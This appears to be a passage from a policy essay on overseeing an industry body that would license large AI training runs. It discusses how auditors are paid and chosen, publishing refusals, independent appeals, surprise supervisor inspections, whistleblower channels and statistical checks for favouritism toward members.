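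Good experimental evidence supports this emphasis on money. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. At plants chosen at random from a group of 473, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to check some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. A compute licensing body could copy this almost exactly by choosing the inspector for Holt's data centre itself and paying from a common fund.

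Publishing each refusal would help outsiders catch a body that favours its members. The Nasdaq scandal came to light because the dealers' prices were public, and spreads fell within a day of the news. Developers will object that their applications contain trade secrets and that a list of security flaws would help thieves. The body can withhold those details for a year and still publish the applicant's name, the rough size of the training run, the legal ground for refusal and the number of days the decision took.

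An appeal has to go to someone other than the people whose decision is being challenged. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the people it was complaining about. The supervisor should hear Fenwick's appeal, which also seems to satisfy the courts. After the Alpine ruling, FINRA changed its rules on expulsion, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). AFRINIC's troubles showed that the law should also limit repeated lawsuits.

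The supervisor must also be able to inspect, investigate and punish without waiting for the body to act. The theory, the laboratory experiment and Peach Bottom all support this remedy more strongly than they support any other. The SEC's record with the NASD shows that unused powers do not deter, so the supervisor should reinspect a few members every year without warning.

The Cato Institute would go further and replace the single body with several small ones, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in its subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The bodies would audit one another and publish measures of their performance. This could work well for testing finished models but would suit training licences poorly, because one run can create both kinds of risk, and Fenwick would need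 permission from every body before starting.

Employees are often the first to know when a company is hiding something. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where informants can receive a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. Axios reported in November, according to Ya Libnan, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. A reporting channel should lead directly to the supervisor and also protect the body's own examiners, who would be the first to hear that a member's file had gone missing.

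Expiry dates have the weakest record. In the Washington Examiner article, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy suggests that any compulsory scheme should lapse after five years unless Congress renews it. But Parliament kept renewing the Stationers' powers, and when about three dozen American states put expiry dates on their agencies in the 1970s and 1980s, legislators renewed most of those too. If the licensing requirement itself expired, developers could also start dangerous training runs without a licence. It would be better to let only the industry body's role expire and have licensing pass to the supervisor. Members would then still have a reason to behave well as the date approached.

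### What an auditor can count

The obvious thing to compare is how often the body refuses members and how often it refuses outsiders. With so few applications, one year's figures mean very little. Suppose the body gets 12 applications a year, eight from members and four from outsiders, and refuses one member and two outsiders. The last column gives the chance that at least this many of the refusals would fall on outsiders if the body treated everyone alike:

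| Period | Members refused | Outsiders refused | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 24% |
| 3 years | 3 of 24 | 6 of 12 | 2% |
| 5 years | 5 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 0.3% |

An auditor would need about three years to be reasonably sure that the results weren't due to luck, and by then an outsider might have run out of money. Even five years of results wouldn't rule out the possibility that the outsiders had worse security. To check, the supervisor can take a sample of old applications, remove the names and have its own engineers decide them again. If they approve many outsiders whom the body refused, or refuse members whom it approved, worse security doesn't explain the results.

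Some figures give an earlier warning because every application produces them:

- days from a complete application to a decision, for members and for outsiders
- requests for further documents in each case
- the cost of the conditions attached to each licence
- the share of refusals that the supervisor reverses on appeal

Fenwick's competitors could do it a great deal of harm with a slow approval, and it would never appear among the refusals.

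The auditor needs other measures to detect leniency, since members rarely complain about it. The auditor can ask who discovered each serious problem at a member's site. If the supervisor, a journalist or an employee found nine out of ten, the body's inspectors aren't looking very hard. The auditor can also compare what the supervisor finds on surprise visits with what the body reported at the same site a few weeks earlier. Fines are more informative as a fraction of what the member gained by breaking the rule than as a total. If members' declared compute keeps landing just below a limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat, somebody should count the chips at their sites.

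The threshold needs watching too. Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* (2026), a newsletter article about the government's voluntary reviews of new models before release, proposes checking whether the official definition covers the leading developers' own models as firmly as everyone else's. It also suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter as testing improves, and how much the developers spend on lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Lobbying alone doesn't show whose interests a company is serving, since a company that fears a disaster would also lobby. The definition would be better evidence, but the government has classified the benchmark behind it, so outsiders can't apply the test. A threshold in FLOP is easier to check, because anyone can look up when it moved, who asked for the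 change, and whose next training run was just on the other side.
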